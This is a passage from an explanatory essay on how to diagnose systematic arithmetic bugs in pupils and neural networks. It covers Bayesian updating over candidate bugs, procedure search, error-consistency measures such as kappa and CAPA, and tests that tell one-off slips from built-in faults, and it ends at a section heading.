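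People often choose test problems badly. Brown and colleagues describe a team of teachers playing the BUGGY game, who saw a simulated pupil answer 13 for 17 + 5. They decided that the pupil was adding the carry back into the same column, so that 7 + 5 = 12 became 1 + 2 = 3. They tested this rule on similar problems, including 18 + 6, and announced that they had found the bug. Their rule gives 51 for 21 + 39, but the program gave 15, and it later gave 21 for 51 + 1707. These answers fit a pupil who ignores the columns and adds up all the digits. Both rules give the same answers to 17 + 5 and 18 + 6, so those problems could not separate them.

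*Are Agents Ready to Teach?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes a better-designed set in its benchmark for AI tutors. One of the benchmark's 354 tasks shows eight subtraction problems answered by a pupil who takes the smaller digit from the larger in every column. Two of the problems need no borrowing, and the pupil gets them right, as the rule predicts. Carelessness would not explain why the correct answers are exactly the ones without borrowing. Three of the problems the pupil gets wrong contain no zeros, which rules out a difficulty only with zeros. To pass, the AI tutor has to state the rule, rather than vaguely diagnose trouble with borrowing, and use the correct answers as evidence for it.

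Education researchers have also studied more systematically how to choose test problems. *Evaluating the Characteristics of Diagnostic Items for Bridging Errors in Multi-Digit Subtraction* (Vermeulen, Béguin and colleagues, 2020) examines which features of a subtraction problem help reveal particular errors. *Psychometric Approach to Error Analysis on Response Patterns of Achievement Tests* (Tatsuoka, Birenbaum and colleagues) proposes using a network of error types to build an adaptive test.

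### Weighing the candidates

Because pupils make slips, one wrong prediction should not eliminate a candidate. Bayes' rule handles this by giving each candidate h a starting probability P(h) and updating it after every answer:

P(h | answers) ∝ P(h) × P(answer 1 | h) × P(answer 2 | h) × …

If the pupil slips with probability ε and there are K possible answers, an answer has probability 1 − ε if h predicts it and ε/(K − 1) if it does not. For example, if ε is 0.1 and the possible answers are the 1,000 numbers from 0 to 999, a predicted answer has probability 0.9 and any other answer about 0.0001. The table shows the probabilities of four candidates, in per cent, after each of a pupil's answers to four problems. The candidates start out equally likely.

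| Item | Pupil's answer | Correct | Smaller-From-Larger | Borrow-Across-Zero | Always-Borrow-Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 305 − 117 | 98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 49.99 | 49.99 |
| 315 − 117 | 198 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 99.98 | 0.01 |
| 402 − 135 | 267 | 50.00 | 0.00 | 50.00 | 0.01 |
| 503 − 246 | 167 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 99.98 | 0.01 |

Two bugs are equally likely after the first answer, and the second answer distinguishes them. The third answer is correct, although Borrow-Across-Zero predicts 177. The correct procedure and Borrow-Across-Zero now each explain two of the three answers and need one slip to explain the other, so they are equally likely. The fourth answer decides between them, because Borrow-Across-Zero predicts 167 and the correct procedure predicts 257.

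When only one of two candidates predicts the observed answer, the odds shift in its favor by a factor of (1 − ε)(K − 1)/ε, which is 8,991 here. When both predict it, the odds stay the same. The factor of 8,991 is too high because the formula treats every wrong answer as an equally likely slip, while real slips are often close to the intended answer. If slips were spread over only 20 nearby answers, a match with one of those answers would change the odds by a factor of 180.

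The starting probabilities matter most when there are few discriminating items. If they followed the paper counts in the earlier table, 13 to 6, then after the answer 98, Borrow-Across-Zero would be about 68 per cent likely and Always-Borrow-Left 32 per cent. For a neural network, an investigator would need a comparable count of faults in similar networks, because the frequencies found in children are a poor substitute.

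Bayes' rule also assumes that the true procedure is on the list. Suppose the list omits Borrow-From-Zero, but the pupil uses it and answers the four items with 288, 198, 367 and 357. The update then gives the correct subtraction procedure and Borrow-Across-Zero 50 per cent each, although each predicts only one of the four answers. An investigator therefore has to check how many of the answers the leading candidate predicts.

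### Searching for a procedure instead of listing it

Other programs build a faulty procedure from basic actions, so nobody has to list it in advance. Langley and colleagues' system, ACM, could add ten to a digit, reduce a digit by one, find a difference and move between columns. For each problem, it searched for sequences of these actions that led to the pupil's answer, then worked out the conditions under which the pupil used each action.

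In one example, the pupil correctly answered 602 for 647 − 45, which reveals little about the procedure used. The next answer, 612 for 885 − 297, could arise only if the pupil had subtracted the top digits 5 and 8 from the larger digits below them, 7 and 9. ACM inferred that the pupil subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column, regardless of which is on top. This procedure, called Smaller-From-Larger, also explained the third answer, 41 for 83 − 44.

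Such a search can become too large. Langley and colleagues estimated that an unrestricted search on a four-column problem would go through about 100 million states, which would take over eleven days at 100 states per second. They reduced this to about 6,560 states, or just over a minute, by forbidding moves that seemed implausible for a pupil. But these restrictions also excluded a real bug, in which the pupil reduces a digit in the bottom row. ACM found plausible models for the common subtraction bugs, but the answer sheets it used were invented and contained no slips.

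Feldman and colleagues developed a more general system that combines basic operations into programs with loops and conditions. Andersen, Gulwani and Popović (2014) had earlier written arithmetic procedures as spreadsheet programs and generated them from worked examples. Feldman's system first searches for operations that could produce each digit the pupil wrote. It then combines repeated operations into loops and keeps only programs that reproduce every answer. For a pupil who writes 46 + 3 = 13, 16 + 8 = 15 and 85 + 6 = 19, it finds a program that adds all three digits.

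The researchers tested the system on addition and subtraction by 296 American pupils. They divided the work into sets of three or four similar problems, of which 868 contained at least one error. They judged by hand that 111 of those sets showed a clear misconception, and the system found a program for 95 of them. The program matched the misconception exactly in 59 of the 111 sets and partly in about another quarter. The system also succeeded on 28 of 40 errors from a textbook for teachers. Most failures involved procedures with too many steps, word problems, or operations that the system did not have. Automatic search therefore still depends on somebody choosing the right basic operations.

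Singla and Theodoropoulos (2022) take a similar approach to programming exercises in *From Solution Synthesis to Student Attempt Synthesis for Block-Based Visual Programming Tasks*. They infer a student's misconceptions to predict what the student will write.

### Accidental fits and held-out problems

A program may reproduce a pupil's answers without using the same method. One pupil in Feldman's data wrote 20 + 70 = 50, 44 + 32 = 12 and 57 + 10 = 47. The pupil seems to have subtracted the smaller digit from the larger in each column instead of adding. The system's program subtracted the bottom digit from the top one where it could, and otherwise wrote a 5 in the tens column. This reproduces all three answers, but for 20 + 80 the program would write 50 and the pupil would probably write 60. When several programs fitted, the system picked one arbitrarily.

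Large libraries of candidate procedures also produce accidental matches. The 76 subtraction bugs, with all their pairs and triples, make 73,226 candidates. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching a test full of unrelated errors, about 73 would match by accident. Brown and VanLehn guarded against this by accepting a bug only if it generated the answers to an entire test.

The usual remedy is to choose a candidate using some of the answers and then test it on *held-out items*, problems not used to choose it. In the BUGGY game, teachers who thought they had found the bug had to answer five new problems as the pupil would. The program tried to include three that the pupil would get wrong and two that the pupil would get right, so the check tested whether the teachers knew when the bug applied as well as what it did.

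Held-out items are useful only if the remaining candidate procedures give different answers to them. The digit-adding program above would pass any number of further tests on two-digit plus one-digit sums, but these would not reveal what the pupil does with three-digit numbers. A child tires after a few dozen questions and may switch bugs by the next day, but a network can answer thousands, and its weights stay fixed unless someone trains it further, so an investigator can reserve most of the items for testing.

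### Faults that no child would have

A library of children's arithmetic bugs is a risky starting point for diagnosing a network. It describes departures from a method that works from right to left on paper, so it omits steps that a language model may get wrong. A library for networks should therefore include faults in splitting tokens into digits, lining up columns and anticipating carries.

Two such candidates for addition are the block procedure, which drops carries between two-digit blocks, and the lookahead rule, which checks only the next column for a carry. The block procedure gets 1267 + 3458 wrong, but the lookahead rule gets it right. On 1426 + 3551, the block procedure correctly gives 4977. The hundreds digits sum to 9, so the lookahead rule chooses randomly between 4977 and 5977, with equal probability. To include the lookahead rule in the Bayesian update, an investigator can split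 the probability 1 − ε equally between the two answers.

A heuristic ensemble can also be a candidate, but only if we specify its rules and votes well enough to predict answers. Otherwise it can't be tested, and it may look like the best explanation merely because every listed algorithm has failed to predict the network's answers. That failure could equally mean that the right algorithm is missing from the list.

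## Measuring whether two systems make the same mistakes

Testing a candidate procedure against a network means comparing their answers to the same items. The same methods work for comparing two networks, or a network and a person. Equal accuracy is weak evidence that two systems use the same procedure, because if each gets 82 per cent of items right, they may fail on exactly the same 18 per cent or have no failures in common.

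### Failing on the same items

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed measuring *error consistency*, which is how far two systems succeed and fail on the same items beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. They used Cohen's κ (kappa), an older statistic for agreement between people who rate the same things:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of items on which the systems are both right or both wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, the share expected by chance is

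c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

The *null model* assumes that the systems make errors independently, as they would if they had nothing relevant in common. κ is 1 if they always succeed and fail on the same items, 0 if they do so only as often as the null model predicts, and negative if they tend to fail on different items.

Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, give counts for two small networks that learned the same function from number theory, one writing numbers in base 15 and the other in base 17. On the same 100,000 items, both were right on 80,997 and both were wrong on 16,955, so c_obs is 0.9795. They disagreed on the other 2,048. If those divide evenly, each network has an accuracy of 82.0 per cent, and

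c_exp = 0.820² + 0.180² = 0.705

κ = (0.9795 − 0.705) / (1 − 0.705) = 0.93

Even if one network was right on all 2,048, κ would still round to 0.93. If the networks' errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on the same item about 3,200 times, instead of 16,955.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret κ using a model in which one system copies the other's success or failure on a fraction of the items and otherwise succeeds or fails independently, with the same accuracy. In this model, κ equals the fraction copied, so the two networks behave as if one had copied the other on 93 per cent of the items.

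Geirhos and his co-authors applied the measure to image recognition. In one test, people and networks classified 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The average κ was 0.33 between two people, but 0.07 between a person and ResNet-50, a standard network. It was also 0.07 between a person and CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system. The κ between the two networks was 0.71, so CORnet-S's errors were much more like ResNet-50's than like a person's.

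Geirhos and colleagues regard similar errors as necessary but not sufficient evidence of a shared method. Different algorithms can give identical outputs, as two correct sorting programs do, so similar errors are not sufficient. However, they are necessary only if the method involves little chance. For example, a model using the lookahead rule for addition guesses whether to carry when the next column sums to 9. If a tenth of the items require a guess, two runs of this rule will each be 95 per cent accurate but have a κ of only 0.47. On a test of only such items, κ would be 0. An investigator should therefore also run each model twice and compare the two runs to see how much agreement to expect from a single method.

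### Giving the same wrong answer

Error consistency does not depend on what the wrong answers are. Suppose one pupil has the bug Borrow-Across-Zero and another has Stops-Borrow-At-Zero. In three-digit subtraction, both fail on exactly the problems that require borrowing from a zero, so κ is 1. But for 305 − 117, the first pupil answers 98 and the second answers 198.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, addressed this with a measure for multiple-choice questions called CAPA, short for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement. It uses the same formula as κ but counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probability that each model gives to every option. If models 1 and 2 give option o the probabilities p₁(o) and p₂(o), their observed agreement on a question is

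Σ_o p₁(o) · p₂(o)

which is the chance that they would pick the same option if each drew at random from its own probabilities. CAPA averages this over all the questions. Its null model gives each correct option the model's average probability of being right, written p̄₁ or p̄₂, and divides the rest equally among the wrong options. With n options per question, the expected agreement is

p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) / (n − 1)

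Two models that always answer with certainty and both miss the same 40 per cent of a set of four-option questions have an error consistency of 1. If they choose the same wrong option on half of the questions they miss, the observed agreement is 0.80, the expected agreement is 0.41, and CAPA is 0.66. If they choose their wrong options at random, CAPA is still 0.55, because they miss the same questions. CAPA therefore rises both when models miss the same questions and when they choose the same wrong options, so a high value doesn't show that they have the same misconceptions.

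Goel and colleagues calculated CAPA for 130 models on two sets of difficult questions, MMLU-Pro and Big Bench Hard. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers, so that a common origin would not explain the similarity. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. In another experiment, nine models graded free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. The graders gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

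A simpler measure is how often two models choose the same wrong option on questions they both get wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) applies it to two public collections of answers. In the first, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. Pairs of models agreed 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they picked among the three wrong options at random. In the second, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Average agreement was 42 per cent, compared with 12.7 per cent for random choices.

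Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. One pair from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. Agreement that high suggests that the two models have a common origin, but it isn't enough to establish one.

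### Tempting options and favourite letters

Uniform random choice is a weak null model for wrong answers, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose models that miss a four-option question choose its three wrong options 70, 20 and 10 per cent of the time. Even if two such models chose independently, they would agree on 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54 per cent of the questions they both missed, which is close to the 60 per cent Kim and colleagues observed.

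How often models choose the same wrong answer varies greatly between questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 MMLU-Pro questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. If the models had chosen at random, about 23 per cent of them would have picked the most popular wrong answer. The actual share was spread fairly evenly between 23 and 100 per cent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. As a result, a majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5, although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions.

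In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used a better null model. They had 38 models answer questions from ten benchmarks five times each. For each pair, they used the other 36 models' answers to estimate how popular each wrong option was. Agreement on wrong answers still exceeded chance, by about 14 per cent of the maximum possible excess. But their calculation assumes that a model is equally likely to fail on every question, so some of the remaining agreement may come from questions that are hard for every model.

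Two models can also share errors without sharing any reasoning if both tend to guess the same letter, such as C, when they don't know the answer. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, analysed 24 models and found that letter preferences were the largest pattern in their errors beyond overall skill. When the options changed places, the pattern stayed with the letter. It depended mostly on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which shows that one unusual system can strongly affect an analysis of many. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, used a null model that preserves how often each model gives each wrong answer. In a small exploratory test, GPT models still shared wrong answers with the two smaller of three Claude models more often than chance, but not with the largest.

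Arithmetic largely avoids these problems because answers aren't chosen from a list of options. A ten-digit sum has billions of possible wrong answers, so two systems that give the same one probably have something in common. Arithmetic answer keys are also reliable. If a key contains mistakes, systems that answer correctly will appear to share an error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this in rough numerical estimates, where the errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59. It flagged 5.5 per cent of the items as possibly mislabelled, but removing them made little difference.

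### What raises and lowers κ

The table gives κ for the two number-theory networks and for some invented cases that show how it can mislead.

| Situation | Accuracies (%) | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The base-15 and base-17 networks | 82 and 82 | 0.980 | 0.705 | 0.93 |
| Independent errors, but half the items are hard for both | 70 and 70 | 0.705 | 0.580 | 0.30 |
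| The weaker system shares every error of the stronger | 95 and 75 | 0.800 | 0.725 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 items, ten errors each, one shared | 99 and 99 | 0.982 | 0.980 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 items, ten errors each, two shared | 99 and 99 | 0.984 | 0.980 | 0.19 |

In the second row, both systems get 95 per cent of the easy items and 45 per cent of the hard ones right. Within each group their errors are independent, but κ is 0.30 because the formula uses only overall accuracy. The obvious remedy is a null model that includes difficulty. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, built one using item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its simplest form, the probability that system j gets item i right is

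P(correct) = σ(a_i θ_j + d_i)

where θ_j is the system's ability, d_i is how easy the item is, a_i is how sharply the item separates strong systems from weak ones, and σ is a function that converts any number into a probability. They treated each answer option as a separate item, so the model could also learn which wrong options were tempting. On the two collections that Kim and colleagues had used, most of the apparent excess agreement disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative.

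Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, and concluded that difficulty did not explain why more accurate models make more similar mistakes. But this check concerns the trend across models, so difficulty could still explain much of the overall level of agreement.

However, correcting for difficulty can also hide real similarity. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess agreement, because the method classed whatever those models all missed as difficult. As they added models from other developers, the excess agreement among OpenAI's models reappeared. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible null model can explain any pattern of agreement as independent behaviour. They advise deciding beforehand, on theoretical grounds, what the null model may explain, and then checking whether the conclusion holds under other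 reasonable choices.

This matters for diagnosing procedures because a shared bug is one reason items are hard. If every network in a study skipped zeros when borrowing, a difficulty estimate based on their errors would rate problems that require borrowing from zero as hard, and controlling for that estimate would hide the bug. It is safer to define difficulty by features that don't depend on the networks' errors, such as the length of the numbers, and to calculate κ among items of similar length. Controlling for the number of borrows from zero would also hide the bug.

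Unequal accuracies limit how high κ can be. In the third row of the table, the stronger system fails only where the weaker one does, but the weaker one has many extra errors, so κ cannot exceed 0.27. If only one system is perfect, κ is 0, and if both are perfect, it is undefined. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems of similar accuracy, ideally about 75 per cent and no more than 90. For a model that rarely fails at short sums, this means testing it on longer ones.

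Near-perfect accuracy also makes κ unstable. In the last two rows, one more shared error doubles it. Klein and colleagues measure this uncertainty by *bootstrapping*. They draw a new sample of the same size from the tested items, with some items repeated and others left out, and recalculate κ. They do this thousands of times, and the middle 95 per cent of the results form a confidence interval. In their simulations with a true κ of 0.5, the interval was still about 0.2 wide at 400 items, so they suggest testing at least 1,000. For the two number-theory networks, with 100,000 items, the interval is only about 0.006 wide.

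Klein and colleagues tested whether κ differs from zero by simulating pairs of independent systems with accuracies like those observed. They also reanalysed a later study by Geirhos and others that ranked 52 image networks by how closely their errors matched people's. The gap between networks and people remained, but every network's confidence interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking.

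### Comparing a model with a candidate procedure

A candidate procedure can serve as the second system when calculating κ, but two separate rates are more informative. *Coverage* is the share of the model's errors for which the candidate predicts the exact wrong answer. The rate of *false predictions* is the share of the candidate's predicted errors that fall on inputs the model gets right.

Suppose a network answers 1,000 three-digit subtractions, 200 of which require borrowing from a zero. It gets 150 wrong. Borrow-Across-Zero predicts the exact wrong answer for 120 of these, so its coverage is 120/150, or 80 per cent. Of the other 30 errors, ten are on problems that require borrowing from a zero and 20 are on problems that don't. The bug also predicts errors on 70 problems that the network gets right, a false-prediction rate of 70/200, or 35 per cent. κ is 0.69, but this figure alone doesn't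 show that the bug explains most of the errors and also predicts far too many. The network may follow the bug only some of the time, or the bug may apply under a narrower condition than the candidate specifies.

Coverage alone favours vague explanations. All 120 of the matching answers have the right units digit, so the class "errors with the right units digit" covers at least as many of the network's errors as the bug does. But one in ten random answers would also fall into that class. Such a class also makes no false predictions, because it describes errors without predicting when they will happen.

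To correct for accidental matches, suppose the candidate really produces a share t of the errors, and the others match it by chance at a rate m. Coverage C is then t + (1 − t)m, which gives

t = (C − m) / (1 − m)

This correction has the same form as κ. With a coverage of 80 per cent, the corrected share is 78 per cent if the chance rate is 10 per cent, but only 50 per cent if the chance rate is 60 per cent.

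The chance rate depends on the null model for wrong answers. *AI-rithmetic* calculates this rate for misalignment errors in long addition, in which a model adds two numbers as if one had been shifted sideways. A wrong answer counts as misaligned if its first six digits match the sum after a shift of up to ten places in either direction. There are 20 such shifts, and the calculation rightly includes them all because a match with any of them would count. Since there are roughly a million possible six-digit beginnings, a random answer would match about 0.002 per cent of the time.

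However, models' wrong answers are not random strings of digits. After a shift of six or more places, the first six digits of the sum are usually the first six digits of one of the original numbers. A model that copied the start of one number and then went wrong would therefore count as misaligned. This probably affects only a minority of the matches, because shifts of one or three places were the most common for most models in the study.

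Accidental matches are more likely for close-carry errors, which are wrong or missing carries at column sums of 9 and 10. In the study, an error fits this pattern if its first wrong digit is off by one in the direction such a mistake would produce. With random digits, the next column sums to 9 or 10, including any carry into it, about 19 per cent of the time. If the first wrong digit were equally likely to be any of the nine wrong digits, about 2 per cent of errors would fit by chance. If it were always off by one, in either direction, nearly 10 per cent would fit.

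An investigator who adds up the coverage of several error classes also has to avoid counting errors twice. Double counting makes little difference in *AI-rithmetic*, where only 543 wrong answers fitted both classes, while 8,081 fitted only misalignment and 9,347 fitted only close carries.

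## Telling one-off slips from built-in faults

When a candidate procedure explains 80 per cent of a network's errors, the rest may be slips or the result of a fault nobody has identified. VanLehn treated a child's error as a probable slip if it didn't recur on a near-identical problem. This test can mislead when applied to a network, because a chance error may recur every time and a built-in fault may show up only half the time.

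### Why repetition proves little

The software running a language model usually samples each token, which means choosing it at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. Many researchers use this setting so that others can reproduce their results.

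Repeating an error on one problem isn't enough to show that a model has a bug, because a bug would also show up on other problems. Suppose a model working on 226 − 68 gives a probability of 51 per cent to the wrong answer, 168, and 49 per cent to the right answer, 158. Under greedy decoding it will answer 168 every time, but a trivial change to the prompt could switch its answer to 158, and the error may be unrelated to its performance on any other problem.

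Even greedy decoding doesn't always give the same output for the same prompt. As *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, computers round the results of additions, so the order of adding affects the last digits, and that order depends on which other requests the machine is handling. If two tokens are nearly tied, the rounding can decide between them. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports running one prompt through the small model Qwen3-8B alone and in four larger batches. Three of the batches gave the same output as the prompt run alone, and the fourth diverged at the 58th token. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of hardware and batch size, and found that more precise 32-bit arithmetic almost eliminated the differences. An answer that changes with the hardware therefore probably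 involved a near tie between tokens. An answer that stays the same may still have been fairly close, because rounding won't reverse a 60–40 split.

### Resampling the same item

A better test is to ask the same question many times with sampling turned on. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to factual questions that models had answered wrongly under greedy decoding. It sampled 15 more answers to each question and called the error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the original. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly as the models got larger, while other errors became much rarer. Self-consistent errors also tended to be specific to one model. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had made a self-consistent error.

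Requiring an error to appear in all 15 samples is strict, since an error that appears in 95 per cent of samples has only a 46 per cent chance of doing so. Tan and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which removes some variation by making likely answers more likely. For example, a one-token answer that has a 70 per cent probability against a single alternative at a temperature of 1 rises to 84 per cent at 0.5.

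Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured repeatability on a scale. They sampled each question at least 30 times and split the model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much individual answers scatter around that average. Averaging E answers divides the variance by E but leaves the bias unchanged, which an experiment with OpenAI's o4-mini confirmed. Variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer. In the Qwen3 family, as models got larger, variance made up a smaller share of their error on easy questions and a larger share on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy.

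Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, object to the way this share behaves. For multiple-choice answers, it is approximately

(1 − m) / (1 − g)

where m is the fraction of samples that give the model's most common answer and g is the fraction that give the right one. If the most common answer is right, m equals g and the share is 1. A model that is right eight times out of nine therefore gets the highest possible score for incoherence, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores only 0.125.

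For diagnosing errors, a score of 1 is reasonable in the first of these cases, since the model usually finds the right answer and its one failure looks like a slip. The score can mislead when comparing models, because as a model improves, it has fewer questions that it always gets wrong, so the variance share can rise even while the model slips less often. Graham and colleagues re-analysed three model families on hard questions and found that the *lapse rate*, how often a model misses a question it usually gets right, was lower in the largest model of each family than in the smallest. Their objection is weaker against the finding about long reasoning. Models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about longest, which should have lowered the variance share, but it rose.

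Resampling can also filter the data before anyone looks for a pattern. Lin and Huang (2026), in *Where Larger Models Excel*, ran a larger and a smaller model ten times each on every question and kept only the questions where the larger model succeeded at least six more times than the smaller one. If both models had a 50 per cent chance of success on each run, a gap that large would appear by chance on about 0.6 per cent of questions.

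These methods don't completely separate bugs from slips. A model using the lookahead rule for addition sometimes has to guess at a carry, so it can get the same sum right on one run and wrong on the next. If we relied on resampling, we would class the wrong answers as variance, although the fault is built into the rule. We can only show that the guessing always happens in the same circumstances by testing other sums.

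### Reworded and fresh items

Rewording a problem changes the input without changing the task. Graham and colleagues offer a way to analyse the results, using entropy as a measure of how widely the answers spread:

total spread = spread within each wording + spread due to the wording

Suppose a model answers 305 − 117 twenty times in each of three wordings, and a third of all its answers are 98 while the rest are the correct 188. The total spread, measured as entropy, is 0.64 nats (the natural-logarithm equivalent of bits). If all the 98s come from one wording, the spread within each wording is zero, and that wording probably triggers a different procedure. If each wording produces 98 about a third of the time, the wording explains almost none of the spread, and chance is the likelier cause. Graham and colleagues asked 29 models 20 factual questions in three framings each. Where the answers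 varied appreciably, most of the variation was within a framing.

The most direct test of a bug is to give the model new problems with the same structure. If the model gives 98 for 305 − 117 because it skips zeros when borrowing, it should give 257 for 604 − 257 instead of the correct 347. An investigator can generate 200 such problems and 200 others of the same length that don't require borrowing from a zero. A consistent bug would produce its predicted wrong answer on nearly all of the first set and very few of the second. Ordinary slips would be about equally common in both.

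Many networks will probably fall between one-off slips and built-in faults, as the models in *AI-rithmetic* did with close carries. A network might make errors on 30 per cent of the items that need a difficult step and 1 per cent of the rest. Calling such errors simply slips or simply a bug would be misleading, so it is more useful to name the step and give its error rate.

### Independent slips and the first error

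The simplest model of slips assumes that a task has n risky steps and that each goes wrong with probability p, whatever happened before. Each step succeeds with probability 1 − p. Because the steps are independent, the probabilities multiply:

P(no errors) = (1 − p)^n

For the first error to fall on step k, the previous k − 1 steps must succeed and step k must fail:

P(first error at step k) = (1 − p)^(k−1) · p

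If every step has the same independent chance of error, the number of steps to the first error follows a geometric distribution. With a 2 per cent error rate per step, a model completes 82 per cent of ten-step tasks without an error, 36 per cent of 50-step tasks and 13 per cent of 100-step tasks. The table shows 1,000 runs of a 100-step task at this rate.

| Steps | Runs still free of errors at the start | Runs with their first error here | Share that fail here |
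|---|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | 1,000 | 397 | 40% |
| 26–50 | 603 | 239 | 40% |
| 51–75 | 364 | 144 | 40% |
| 76–100 | 220 | 87 | 40% |

The early steps are no riskier than the late ones, even though nearly half of the 867 failed runs go wrong in the first quarter. More runs fail early because more are still intact. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) warns against a related mistake, which is to treat a falling share of intact runs as evidence of a rising error rate. That share falls with length even when the error rate is constant, so the paper measures the rate separately in successive slices of the task, as the last column does.

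A built-in fault can make accuracy decline exponentially, just as slips can. The block procedure, which drops carries between two-digit blocks, never slips, but its accuracy is exactly (1 − p)^n, where p = 0.495 and n is the number of places where a carry could be lost. Random digits trigger the fault at random places, so across many different sums the position of the first error also follows a geometric distribution. Repeating one sum with sampling on distinguishes the two, because the block procedure goes wrong at the same place every time, while slips occur at different places.

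Real models only partly fit the independent-slip formula. In *seqBench*, Ramezanali, Vazifeh and Santi (2025) had models find routes through mazes with locked doors, and success fell exponentially with route length. The fitted curves correspond to an error rate of about 1 per cent per move for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 46 per cent for the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B. However, first errors came earlier on longer problems. A constant error rate doesn't predict this, because the fifth move would be equally risky whether ten moves remained or a hundred.

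Assuming that failures are independent can also underestimate how often a model succeeds. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.5 completed 94.9 per cent of single tasks that involved calling other software. If its failures were independent, it would finish about 35 per cent of 20-task chains, but it finished 72.7 per cent. Part of the gap arises because the grading checked fewer of the intermediate results in a chain.

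### Errors that cause more errors

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can carry out a simple procedure over many turns when they don't have to devise it. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers from −99 to 99 to common five-letter words. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. A wrong answer therefore couldn't come from a bad plan or missing knowledge.

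A model with a constant error rate of 1 per cent would have even odds of completing 69 such steps without an error, or 693 steps if the rate were 0.1 per cent. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even Qwen3-32B, the best of those tested without written reasoning, made an error within 15 turns in more than half its runs. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5 per cent per turn to produce that result. The researchers scored each turn against the model's own previous total, even if that total was wrong, so that one slip didn't count as an error on every later turn. Accuracy per turn still fell as the task went on.

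To find out why, they replaced the record of the model's earlier answers with an invented one and varied how many of its totals were wrong. With a correct record, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the text was part of the problem. The largest models remained nearly perfect. But when the record contained errors, all of these models made more errors of their own, and increasing their size didn't help. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text will continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes. Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before each answer didn't show the effect, even when every earlier total was wrong.

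A string of similar errors late in a conversation can look like a built-in fault even if it began with one slip. It is safer to start each item in a new conversation and, in long tasks, to give most weight to the first error.

Other studies have found that errors cluster but haven't shown that one causes the next. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, report an error rate of 8.9 per cent after a wrong step, compared with 3.1 per cent after a correct one. As *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out about such comparisons, errors don't fall on tasks at random, so a hard task could cause both errors. Sinha's invented records avoid this problem because the researchers chose where to put the errors.

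Guo and colleagues propose that the error rate rises steadily with each step. In their permutation puzzles, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, succeeded 78 per cent of the time at ten moves. With a constant error rate per move, it would have succeeded 47 per cent of the time at 30 moves, but its actual success rate was 34 per cent.

If the errors at each step are slips, voting should remove them. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes just over a million moves. The system asked for each move separately, sampled until one answer had a sufficient lead, and discarded responses that showed signs of trouble. Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one, so this success is good evidence that the system had no built-in fault on the moves it faced. But asking for each move separately also keeps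 the model from seeing its earlier errors, so the result doesn't show that a model working through the puzzle in one long answer would fail only through independent slips.

### Noise that builds up with length

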